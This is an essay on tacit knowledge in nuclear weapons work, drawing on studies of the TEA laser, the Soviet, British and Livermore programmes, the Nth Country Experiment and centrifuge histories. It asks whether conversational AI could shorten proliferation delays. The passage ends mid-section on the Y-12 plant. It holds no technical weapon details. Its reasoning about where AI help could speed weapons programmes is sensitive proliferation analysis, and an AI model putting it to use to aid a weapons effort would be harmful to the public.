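# Tacit Knowledge in Nuclear Weapons Work and Whether Conversational AI Can Convey It

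## The three kinds of tacit knowledge and what a conversation can carry

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. A baker uses it to feel when dough has been kneaded enough, and a violinist uses it to adjust her bowing to an unfamiliar hall. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy in the mid-twentieth century. Historians and sociologists of science have since used it to explain why techniques spread between laboratories more slowly than the papers that describe them.

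Nuclear weapons are one test case for ideas about tacit knowledge. If making them depends on skill that people carry, then published information is not enough to make one, and the skill might die out with its holders. Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (*Studies in Intelligence*, 2013) that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but that the programme will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. A new question is whether conversational AI (general-purpose models that answer, ask and adapt in dialogue) could shorten that delay. Such a model can respond to a learner in ways a document cannot, but it has never done the work.

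### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi's best-known sentence on tacit knowledge is "we can know more than we can tell". He had political reasons for caring about the subject. Dennis recounts that Polanyi feared state planning of research and helped to form a Society for the Freedom of Science in 1940. Polanyi thought tacit knowledge was too personal ever to be passed on to officials, so only working researchers could run science. Later users of the concept have mostly ignored its politics.

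Polanyi's favourite example was the bicycle. Most riders cannot say how they stay upright. Polanyi explained that a cyclist who starts to tip steers towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. This rule is correct, but learning it does not teach a beginner to ride, because they would fall before they could work out the curve.

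This literature distinguishes tacit from explicit knowledge. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is whatever nobody has formulated completely in that way, "and perhaps cannot". This definition covers both knowledge that nobody has yet written down and knowledge that nobody could write down. Those are very different obstacles, and the definition leaves open which of them a learner faces.

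The sociologist Harry Collins instead defines tacit knowledge by how it is passed on. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) counts as tacit whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, pass on in formulae, diagrams, descriptions and instructions. Conversational AI fits this definition awkwardly because it offers only description and instruction, yet it responds to the particular person, which until recently was possible only through personal contact.

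### A laser that resisted copying

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the study that brought tacit knowledge into the sociology of science, concerned an ordinary piece of laboratory equipment, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this new kind of gas laser early in 1970, having first operated it two years before and kept it secret. It was not large and cost between £500 and £2,000. Anybody who had built one could build another of the simpler type in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built or were building one and interviewed the physicists. He later did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

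Nobody Collins spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. Apart from the Canadian originators, every laboratory had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved somebody moving for a longer period. He twice heard of a failed attempt to learn from an informant who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

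Contact did not guarantee success either, because the experienced laboratories did not fully understand their own device. One builder had four contradictory theories of how it worked. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory tried to follow the equations and could not. But a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

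Fifty years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one thing the failed copies had lacked. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but this made its lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode. The instructions could have conveyed this in a single sentence if anyone writing them had realized it was important.

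Collins accepted that a laboratory working only from print might still build the laser by reinventing it. Two European laboratories had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He also conceded that he had picked an unusual field, a new and experimental one where tacit knowledge would be easy to see. The study is therefore good evidence about techniques that their inventors do not yet understand, but weaker evidence about old techniques with settled explanations and equipment that anyone can buy.

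### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he admits that all his earlier writings had conflated them.

According to Chicago Reference's summary of the book, relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe in principle if someone put in the effort. It goes untold because someone is keeping it secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, a grandmother writing down a recipe leaves out that the butter should be soft because in her kitchen it always is. Collins now classes much of what the laser builders learned from one another as relational.

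Somatic tacit knowledge is held in a trained body, as when someone balances on a bicycle. Collins holds that science can in principle make such knowledge explicit, as Polanyi's formula does for balance, and that the difficulty comes from the speed and build of human beings. On the Moon, he suggests, a bicycle would topple slowly enough for a rider to follow the formula while riding.

Riding the same bicycle in traffic takes collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community and which people acquire by taking part in its life. The rider has to judge whether a driver's glance means "go ahead" and when to give up her legal right of way, and the answers differ from city to city. Knowledge Problem (2010), an economics blog, quotes the book's main illustration, language. English speakers collectively decide what counts as good English, the language keeps changing, and each speaker only borrows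 it. Collins regards collective knowledge as the only real mystery of the three. He thinks that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he includes that qualification deliberately because someone may explain social life tomorrow.

The three kinds usually occur together in any one activity, so a whole trade should not be classified under one of them. Collins raised this objection when a reviewer offered the skill of a master craftsman as an example of relational knowledge. He argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The kinds also feel the same to a learner. Until someone spells out a trick, learning it takes the same time beside a person who knows it as learning a touch or a standard of judgment does. So the fact that novices needed a teacher doesn't establish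 which kind of knowledge the teacher supplied, or whether something other than a teacher could have supplied it.

### How researchers infer that a skill is tacit

Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly. One way to infer it is to watch or interview experts who perform reliably but cannot state the rules they follow. MacKenzie and Spinardi did this with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. But an expert may leave a rule unstated for several reasons. The expert may be hiding something. Some of the laser builders admitted to Collins, only after detailed technical probing, that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor would not think to ask about what mattered. The expert may never have been asked the right question. Or a rule may exist that practitioners do not need, as with the bicycle.

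Because MacKenzie and Spinardi kept their interviews to unclassified matters, some of what a weapons designer described to them as judgment may have been reasoning he was not free to explain. Experts can also mislead when they do state their rules. The laboratory that handed over the electrode equations conveyed a requirement for precision that the banister rail showed to be unnecessary.

The other way is to find that competent people follow the written instructions and do not get the result. This test can mislead, even though it looks more objective, as a case that Collins followed in the 1990s shows. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals rang for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. This is measured by the quality factor, or Q. The Russians claimed values up to 400 million, while nobody in the West had got beyond about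 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then worked in Glasgow for a week and left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying to match the Moscow figure with it, suspending the crystal in twenty different ways, but fell far short.

The three weeks of failure were due to the piece itself, although an observer who had stopped there would have blamed a lack of skill. When the group wrote to Moscow, the Russian checked the laboratory notebooks and found that the piece had never been as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another one, and after a further week of work they measured a Q of over 100 million. Collins did think that missing skill explained part of the twenty-year delay.

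Instructions can also fail because they are bad, and Collins's two accounts of the laser conflict on how good the published instructions were. In Physics Today he recalled "very good information in the journals". In 1974 he had written that the early articles did little more than claim priority, and that some builders thought them more misleading than helpful. The earlier account seems more likely to be right because he wrote it closer to the events. If it is right, the failed copies are partly evidence that the authors withheld information.

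When a group succeeds by working from paper, its success can hide the need for tacit knowledge, because the group may have brought the necessary skill from somewhere else. Dennis points out that American experimental physicists of the 1930s had commonly grown up with amateur radio and arrived in the laboratory already able to solder, trace faults and read a circuit diagram. What counts as tacit also changes with time. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine that does the job. Sociologists call such equipment a black box, because people can use it without having the skill it replaces.

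### Weapons work as a set of occupations

Making a nuclear weapon takes several groups of people with different skills. Chemists, engineers and plant operators produce the materials. Metallurgists and machinists fabricate the parts, and others assemble them. Designers, most of them physicists, decide what the parts should be and rely on large simulation programs, which the laboratories call codes, to predict how a weapon will behave. Test crews and instrument specialists measure how it behaves in tests. Dennis stresses that machinists and assemblers had tacit knowledge of their own, as essential as the designers'. The mix of relational, somatic and collective knowledge presumably differs from group to group, with touch mattering more at a workbench and shared judgment more in a design office.

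### A manual, a model and a master

Someone learning to bake bread may find that the loaves keep coming out dense. A manual has the same instructions for every reader, so the learner has to work out which step went wrong. With a conversational model of late 2026, the learner can share a photograph of the cut loaf or a video of the kneading, be asked how warm the kitchen was, get the same point explained again in simpler terms, and keep asking follow-up questions. A master baker can provide all this help and can also feel the dough.

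The model's advantage over the manual should be largest with relational knowledge, where the obstacle is often a question that nobody asked. A physicist who doesn't know that the length of a lead matters won't think to ask about it. A model shown a picture of the bench might point this out unprompted, if someone had recorded it or the model could work it out from general physics. In 1971 it was not in the articles that British laboratories were working from, and good physicists were not working it out.

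A model may fail as did the informants who could not teach others to build the laser, because it too may have all the particulars without having built anything. Two reported failures are weak evidence, and a model can draw on many builders' accounts where such accounts exist. But the likely reason for those failures also applies to a model, since someone who has only heard about a device can repeat the details but has trouble telling which of them determine whether it works. Still, telephone calls were among the contacts that helped the British laboratories, so talk alone could convey some of the knowledge, at least when the person on the other end had a working laser.

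A model's lack of a body clearly limits how it can teach somatic knowledge. It can comment on a string player's bow arm in a video, but it cannot feel how hard the bow presses on the string. The gap between model and master may still be narrower than it looks, because a master cannot pass on a bodily skill directly either. MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that adults teach children to ride a bicycle by showing them what to do and then encouraging them through a slow process full of mistakes. Much of this teaching is demonstration and encouragement, and the rest is physical support, such as holding the saddle.

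Collective knowledge is a harder case. Collins argued, before the present kind of conversational model existed, that people should not speak of machines as having knowledge at all, because machines do not share human social life. Fluent models cast doubt on that view, because language is his chief example of collective knowledge and they learned it largely from text, without growing up among speakers. Apparently a machine can pick up a good part of a community's judgment from its writing. This should work best for communities that write a lot and publish it. A workshop where people decide whether a part is good enough by looking at it together leaves much less in writing, and a weapons laboratory keeps much of what it writes secret. A model trained on what remains may learn to talk well about the work without being able to judge it.

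A master also gives a learner a reason to keep going. The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian figures after a few days in Moscow, where they watched how carefully the Russians worked. Collins found that they kept believing them through months of failure, though they had not seen a single high measurement. Later, in Glasgow, they saw their visitor correctly predict which adjustments would make things worse. Another physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. A learner can read in a model's output that a method works, but must still decide whether to believe it after repeated failures.

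## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons might not be permanent. Most writers on nuclear weapons assume that it is, and one group of American defence scholars compared their discovery to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that diagrams, data and textbooks will survive anything short of a social catastrophe once enough copies exist. But skills decay without practice, and they can die out if nobody learns them from the last practitioners. If making a nuclear weapon depends on such skills, and everybody stopped designing and producing weapons for perhaps two generations, the surviving documents would not be enough to start again. People could still make nuclear weapons, but they would have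 to reinvent them.

The two sociologists compare this with flint knapping, the making of stone tools. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skills of Stone Age knappers, which had long been extinct in industrial societies. The archaeologists had no instructions to follow, and it is hard to tell whether they recovered the original skills or invented new ones.

MacKenzie and Spinardi take no position on whether such a long pause is likely or desirable, and their argument does not depend on either. It does depend on evidence that tacit knowledge matters in weapons work. Some of that evidence comes from the history of Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory, where turning nuclear physics into a weapon proved far harder than the physicists had expected. The designers they interviewed also said they relied on judgment they could not write down. The remaining evidence is the spread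 of nuclear weapons from one country to another, which shows what happened when people tried to repeat what others had already done.

### Two predictions about copying

The first prediction is that learners must create tacit knowledge again unless they spend a long time working beside people who already have it. Copying a book is much easier than writing one, but there is no reason in principle why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it the first time. The second prediction is that attempted copies will differ from the original, because the copyists have to fill the gaps in their instructions with their own skills.

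If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with the right material, the published physics and a detailed diagram of a weapon should be able to copy it quickly and exactly. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the record seems at first to support this view. When they wrote, five countries besides the United States had carried out nuclear explosions, and three more had, or had once had, the ability to do so. Most had developed this ability with little personal contact with earlier programmes. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked.

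The dates are less favourable. In the two authors' chronology, each of the next four countries to test a weapon took longer than the Americans had.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Veterans of an earlier design team? | Tried to copy an earlier weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
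| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Years are a crude measure of difficulty, because a smaller team can take longer without doing more work in total. Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff by 1945. The British had a little over 1,000 people working on the weapon at the start of 1952, and the French project had about 750 in 1957 and three times as many in 1959, not counting those who produced plutonium. The starting dates are debatable too, since the Soviet Union had run a small research project during the war. The table is good evidence that later countries found no dramatic shortcut, but it doesn't show that the task was as hard for them as for the first country.

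As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, France and China developed their own designs. Some French physicists had taken part in the Manhattan Project, but they had worked on producing materials. China had more help. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and in 1957 promised a prototype bomb, but did not deliver it. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the designers went home in 1960, they left behind shredded papers from which the Chinese recovered useful data. Both countries struggled mainly with practical engineering and much less with nuclear physics.

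### A stolen description and a manual written from memory

The Soviet project comes closest to a test of whether documents are enough without the people who wrote them. Nobody on the Soviet team had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the team had a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British, had given them to Soviet intelligence. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, received the papers with a few trusted colleagues in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

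The copy still took four years. When Khariton first asked for 70 people, somebody asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. His team repeated the Americans' calculations and experiments, and he later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The scientists were also amateurs at production, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to run it. The papers did save some effort because, together with a history of the project that the American government published in 1945, they gave the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

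Much of this account comes from Khariton, who had reason to stress how much his own people had done. Repeating the experiments also doesn't prove that the papers lacked anything, because anyone working from stolen documents would want to check them. The case only weakly supports the second prediction, because those involved described their weapon as "very close" to the original, with minor differences.

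Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, before an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. They had to leave the written records behind, so when Britain began its own project in 1947, they helped compile a working manual from memory. They hoped to duplicate the American bomb without repeating all the work of Los Alamos. Fuchs, whose spying nobody had yet discovered, was especially useful because he remembered the work unusually well and, unlike his colleagues, had taken papers with him.

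The veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle clearly. They knew less about how to make the parts, because Los Alamos had divided its work among many groups and the British had not been in all of them. The 1944 plans for a post-war research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, had allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. It often had to invent production techniques, which the women on the production line then practised until they could use them reliably. The team solved some serious problems only in the last months before the test.

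The British took a year longer than the Soviet team, which had no veterans. If tacit knowledge travels with people, the British should have been faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the delay partly to government organisations with different priorities, which were reluctant to release skilled staff, and partly to Britain having less to spend on producing material. These explanations are plausible, but the more of the delay they account for, the less can be attributed to missing skill.

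The British weapon differed from the American one, but partly because the British applied a stricter safety rule to carrying the bomb in an aircraft. William Penney, the head of the project, changed the design in 1950 to meet this rule, and the team changed it again in 1951. Deliberate changes do not show that the original design was impossible to copy. Dennis nevertheless counts both the British and Soviet projects as cases in which people reinvented the tacit knowledge instead of receiving it.

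### Livermore's failures and Pakistan's cookbook

All these countries had to produce their own material while they designed their weapons, so a lack of design skill was only one possible cause of delay. A case inside the United States avoids this difficulty. In September 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which could draw on the national stock of material. Staff with the right security clearance could also consult the diagrams and data that Los Alamos had accumulated, but few of them had ever designed a nuclear weapon. The core of the laboratory was a group of about forty people from Berkeley, half of them physicists with recent doctorates. Bad relations with Los Alamos also made it difficult to learn face to face.

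Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos photographed it first. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

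Dennis takes this as a sign that capable people with full access to classified information can still find it hard to make a weapon. However, Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its failures suggest that reading the files did not teach people to judge whether an untried idea would work. Nobody tested whether the same people could have repeated a proven design. Livermore could also risk failure more easily because somebody else had made the material. A country preparing its first test had usually spent years and a large part of its budget on producing material, so it had good reason to be cautious. This may be why first tests abroad succeeded when Livermore's did not.

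According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon it had tested in 1966, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds, from later press reports, that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. He thinks the gift did very little to speed up Pakistan's weapons program.

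If these reports are accurate, Pakistan had both a design and the material and was still delayed for years. That would be the strongest support in the record for MacKenzie and Spinardi, because a lack of material could not explain the delay. But the case is also one of the worst documented. The evidence comes from officials and journalists, and neither they nor the scholars who cite them establish when Pakistan could first have made a working weapon.

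### Iraq and the equipment it bought

Most of these programmes are more than half a century old. Since then, manufacturers have turned much of what the early teams did by hand into black boxes that later programmes could buy. By the mid-1990s, for example, a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s was neither difficult nor expensive to buy. If a machine now does the work of a skilled person, the early history may be a poor guide to how hard the task is today.

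MacKenzie and Spinardi answered this objection with the example of Iraq, whose programme international inspectors examined closely after the Gulf War of 1991. It had begun in the mid-1970s, with high priority, plenty of money and a fairly large technical workforce. Its staff searched the published literature thoroughly and bought equipment from companies in seven countries, although some purchases never reached Iraq. By 1991 they had produced at least five designs. An American weapons designer judged them "all primitive", though each was better than the last, and the Iraqis had not settled on a final one. They had also failed to produce fissile material on the scale they needed. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute both failures largely to a lack of skilled people.

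Iraq had other troubles. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor that Iraq may have intended as its source of plutonium, and the programme had to turn to a harder way of obtaining material. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggested in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* that Iraq's own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions might have limited it. Experts disagree about how close the programme was to success in 1991.

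Libya went further than Iraq in trying to solve the problem by buying technology. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for producing weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, because the country had already bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in its armed forces could operate. The full system seems never to have arrived, so his doubt remains a reasonable guess. Both countries bought more technology than they had skilled people to use. Kemp thinks both programmes probably lacked good management too, so it is hard to say which shortage did more harm.

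### What MacKenzie and Spinardi concede

MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim to have proved their case. They acknowledged that the dates in the table cover both producing the material and designing the weapon, and that producing the material took far more money and people. Nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. How fast a country works also depends on how badly it wants the result and what it can spend. They therefore refused to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon".

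They also allowed that the missing knowledge might not have been tacit, and that the physicists may simply not have known things metallurgists and engineers had already written down. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but note that historians had not studied it with this question in mind. The possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because if the knowledge was in another profession's textbooks, a physicist could have looked it up or asked somebody who had read them, without an apprenticeship.

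Later programmes knew that a nuclear weapon could work, which Los Alamos did not, so they had less reason to take early failures as a sign that the task was impossible. After the American bombs of 1945, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Britain's test in 1952 undermined a belief in France that only a superpower could build such a weapon, and China's test in 1964 similarly encouraged developing countries. This knowledge would survive a long pause in weapons work, so anybody reinventing nuclear weapons would start with more confidence than the Americans had in 1942 and would know from published history which general approaches had succeeded.

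The hydrogen bomb shows that later attempts can be much easier than the first. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test. China took three, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and France eight. This goes against the first prediction. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter less at this step than in making a first atomic weapon, and note that doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible helped delay the Americans.

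Relevant skill can also come from civilian industry, especially nuclear power. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that states that succeeded almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom trained abroad early in the programme. South Africa sent people to American and European laboratories, where they learned mostly about peaceful technology. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Unemployed Soviet weapons scientists never moved in large numbers to states such as Libya and North Korea, although Western governments had feared they would. Dennis mentions one apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have taught Iranian engineers.

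If Carrigan is right, working beside a veteran weapons designer can't be essential, because people with experience of related work can find out the rest by trial and error, though they lose time and equipment doing so. She gives an example from Iran's work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A significant number of them destroyed themselves, and the engineers could not at first see why. They eventually found the cause themselves, a small matter of working practice that their ample information had not included. Somebody who had made the same mistake could have told them in a sentence, so this was relational tacit knowledge. Its absence led to the loss of machines and probably some weeks, but did not stop the programme.

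Finally, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that they could not rule out the possibility that a cruder weapon would take much less skill to make. Every well-documented programme had aimed at an arsenal, with the first weapon as a step towards better ones. Nobody was known to have tried for much less, and experts disagreed about whether that would take much less skill.

### Three physicists and a library

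Livermore had already examined part of this question in secret. In its Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The name came from a worry at the time about how many more countries would get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, has compiled what is publicly known about the experiment. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began it with new doctorates and one-year appointments. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left a year later. The work took three years instead of one, though they did it part-time.

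The physicists could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited their report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The managers evidently thought that an expert's reactions could teach the physicists something that the library could not. After finishing the design, Dobson and Selden toured government agencies to brief officials on it. They didn't learn whether it would have worked until after their final briefing, when Frank told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as Hiroshima.

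Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes from this that new nuclear powers are limited by access to material, not by scientific know-how. But nobody built the weapon. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had the factories and workshops to make it, so the experiment did not test the skills of machinists, chemists or plant operators, which gave the Soviet and British teams most of their trouble. The physicists were also not typical. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory selected strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

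The physicists may also have had more expert help than the phrase "unclassified sources" suggests. According to Nautilus, they could describe a test they wanted to run, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back. A real country would have had to run the test or trust its own calculation. The National Security Archive mentions only unclassified computing and other technical support, and the reports are still heavily censored, so it is unclear how much difference this help made.

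Even so, the experiment counts against part of the uninvention thesis. Dobson and his colleagues had no experienced designers to learn from, yet their first design was one that an experienced designer thought would work. MacKenzie and Spinardi had described the role of judgment as "more disputable" for simple weapons than for the sophisticated ones their interviewees designed. Their argument is stronger for the step from a drawing to a working object, which the experiment did not include.

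### Centrifuges and ordinary engineering

Kemp's criticism concerns the production of material. In 1945 the American plant that separated uranium used more electricity than the whole of Canada, and a country that had to build an industry on this scale could lack the skill for many parts of the work. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that the gas centrifuge has changed this, and that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s type without foreign help.

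His evidence comes from studying 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewing technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, as he told MIT News. The manufacturing tools needed were state of the art in the 1950s, but the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary industry overtook them. Some teams were very small. Australia's started with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

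Not all of these histories show countries working alone. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, quotes an earlier article in which Kemp counted at least twenty countries that had "built or acquired" the technology, and those that acquired it may have had considerable help. But his later article lists more than a dozen that developed it independently. An earlier study by the American contractor Union Carbide, published by the National Security Archive after its declassification, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small plant, but that it would need help from more experienced countries to do so sooner.

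The centrifuge histories seriously challenge the expectation that tacit knowledge will keep a technology rare. They are less of a problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi, who had said that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people systematise skills and build them into machines. The histories also cover only one stage of the work. Most of the countries Kemp studied chose not to build weapons, so their success with centrifuges does not show how they would have managed the later stages.

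Kemp still sees one difficult requirement, that a state must know how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that did not. He treats this ability as a matter of institutions, but people mostly learn to coordinate specialists and catch problems early by working in organisations that already do it well. The ability therefore resembles collective tacit knowledge. If so, Kemp's history shows that tacit skill has become less important in hands-on technical work but is still important in management.

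### Delay and detection

Dennis's view that missing tacit knowledge delays a programme but does not stop it fits the record better than either extreme. Every country in the table eventually succeeded, but all took longer than one would expect if documents were enough. Dennis expects a state to be hard to stop if it has money, time and a civilian nuclear programme and makes weapons a priority, as North Korea did, but he thinks other governments can use the delay for diplomacy or economic pressure.

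MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows movement without preventing it. They hope that after a long enough pause, rebuilding an arsenal would take so much work that others would notice before it was finished. But Kemp argues that secret centrifuge programmes are enormously difficult to detect, so the delay might pass without anyone outside the country knowing there was something to respond to.

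Nobody has yet observed an uninvention of nuclear weapons. Every programme on record began while other countries' designers were alive and while universities and industry were training people in related skills. The record therefore shows how a craft in current use spreads between countries, and is only indirect evidence about recovering one that has died out. Nor has anyone separated the delays that missing skill caused in these programmes from other delays. Britain's five years, for example, also included disputes over staff, a shortage of money for producing material and two changes of design.

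## Production problems in the Manhattan Project

The physicists who planned the American atomic bomb expected designing it to be a small job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, guessed that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn John Manley, an experimental physicist, drew up plans for a laboratory of 43 people. Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. By 1945 Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff.

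Oppenheimer's figure of six included only theorists, so comparing it with the 3,000 is misleading. Manley's plan covered the whole laboratory but was still too low by a factor of about seventy. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that made it. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute more of it to practical work that had looked simple in advance. For example, the physicists had expected to buy one major component from the armed forces, but nobody there made anything suitable, so the laboratory had to do most of the design and testing itself.

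Difficult practical work doesn't always depend on tacit knowledge. In the spring of 1944, physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors differed in a crucial way from the tiny samples they had studied before, and they had to abandon one of their planned designs. No experienced colleague could have warned them, because nobody had worked with plutonium from a reactor.

In other cases, someone outside the laboratory had the missing skill. Los Alamos hired an entomologist and other biologists because they knew how to handle very small samples. Its theorists also had difficulty with a problem in fluid motion, which they had treated too formally. Geoffrey Taylor, an immensely experienced British specialist, came to help. By one account, most of the "simple intuitive considerations" that gave the physicists real understanding came from discussions with him. This is good evidence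 that an expert can pass on some judgment by talking, although Taylor's listeners were among the best physicists in the world.

Most of the project's workers were in the factories. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who supervised the production plants, oversaw about 125,000 people, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). If making a bomb depends heavily on unwritten skill, the production problems at these plants should show it.

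### The missing barrier at Oak Ridge

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, but the bomb needed the rarer and slightly lighter uranium-235. One way to separate them was gaseous diffusion, in which a uranium gas passes through a very fine filter, called a barrier, and the lighter form gets through a little more easily. The theory was straightforward, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a history of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The most basic practical problem was finding a suitable barrier.

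In December 1942 a review committee judged diffusion the separation method most likely to succeed. Researchers at Columbia University and their industrial partner, the M. W. Kellogg Company, had not yet developed a suitable barrier. They had also not produced any samples of enriched uranium, according to Atomic Archive's *The K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. President Roosevelt nevertheless approved a full-scale plant at an estimated cost of $100 million.

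Construction started in May 1943. By late summer there was still no barrier, and the managers gave the plant a smaller role, according to Atomic Archive's *Downgrading K-25*. It would enrich the uranium only partly, and another Oak Ridge plant would finish the work. The managers chose a barrier in January 1944, but they still had no acceptable one in April, when the first sections of the plant were ready for testing. A full solution didn't seem near until late that year. Production began in February 1945, and the plant eventually cost $500 million.

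General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, did not tell President Roosevelt that the work was not going well. He explained in *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, that he saw no reason to.

These accounts credit the solution to several companies rather than a single inventor. James Stowers, an army engineer, spent much of his time getting the companies to work together. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to *James C. Stowers's Interview* describes him as negotiating the divide between the civilian and military contributors. Seidel, Baym and colleagues (1993), in *The Early Materials Program*, a chapter of the technical history *Critical Assembly*, write that progress was slow because the barrier was technically hard to make and because it was difficult to coordinate Kellogg's employees with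 Columbia's researchers.

The technical difficulty cannot have been a failure to pass on tacit knowledge, because in 1943 nobody knew how to make the barrier. The coordination problem is less clear. If the company's engineers or the university's researchers knew something the other group needed, and nobody passed it on, the missing knowledge was relational. The manufacturers presumably also developed bodily skills and tricks as they learned to make the barrier in quantity, but these would have resulted from solving the problem.

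### High-school graduates at the controls

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium with large electromagnetic machines called calutrons. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, had developed them, and his staff knew how to run them. Until 1943 every operator had either a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*. Nichols worried that the plant might need hundreds or even thousands of people with doctorates.

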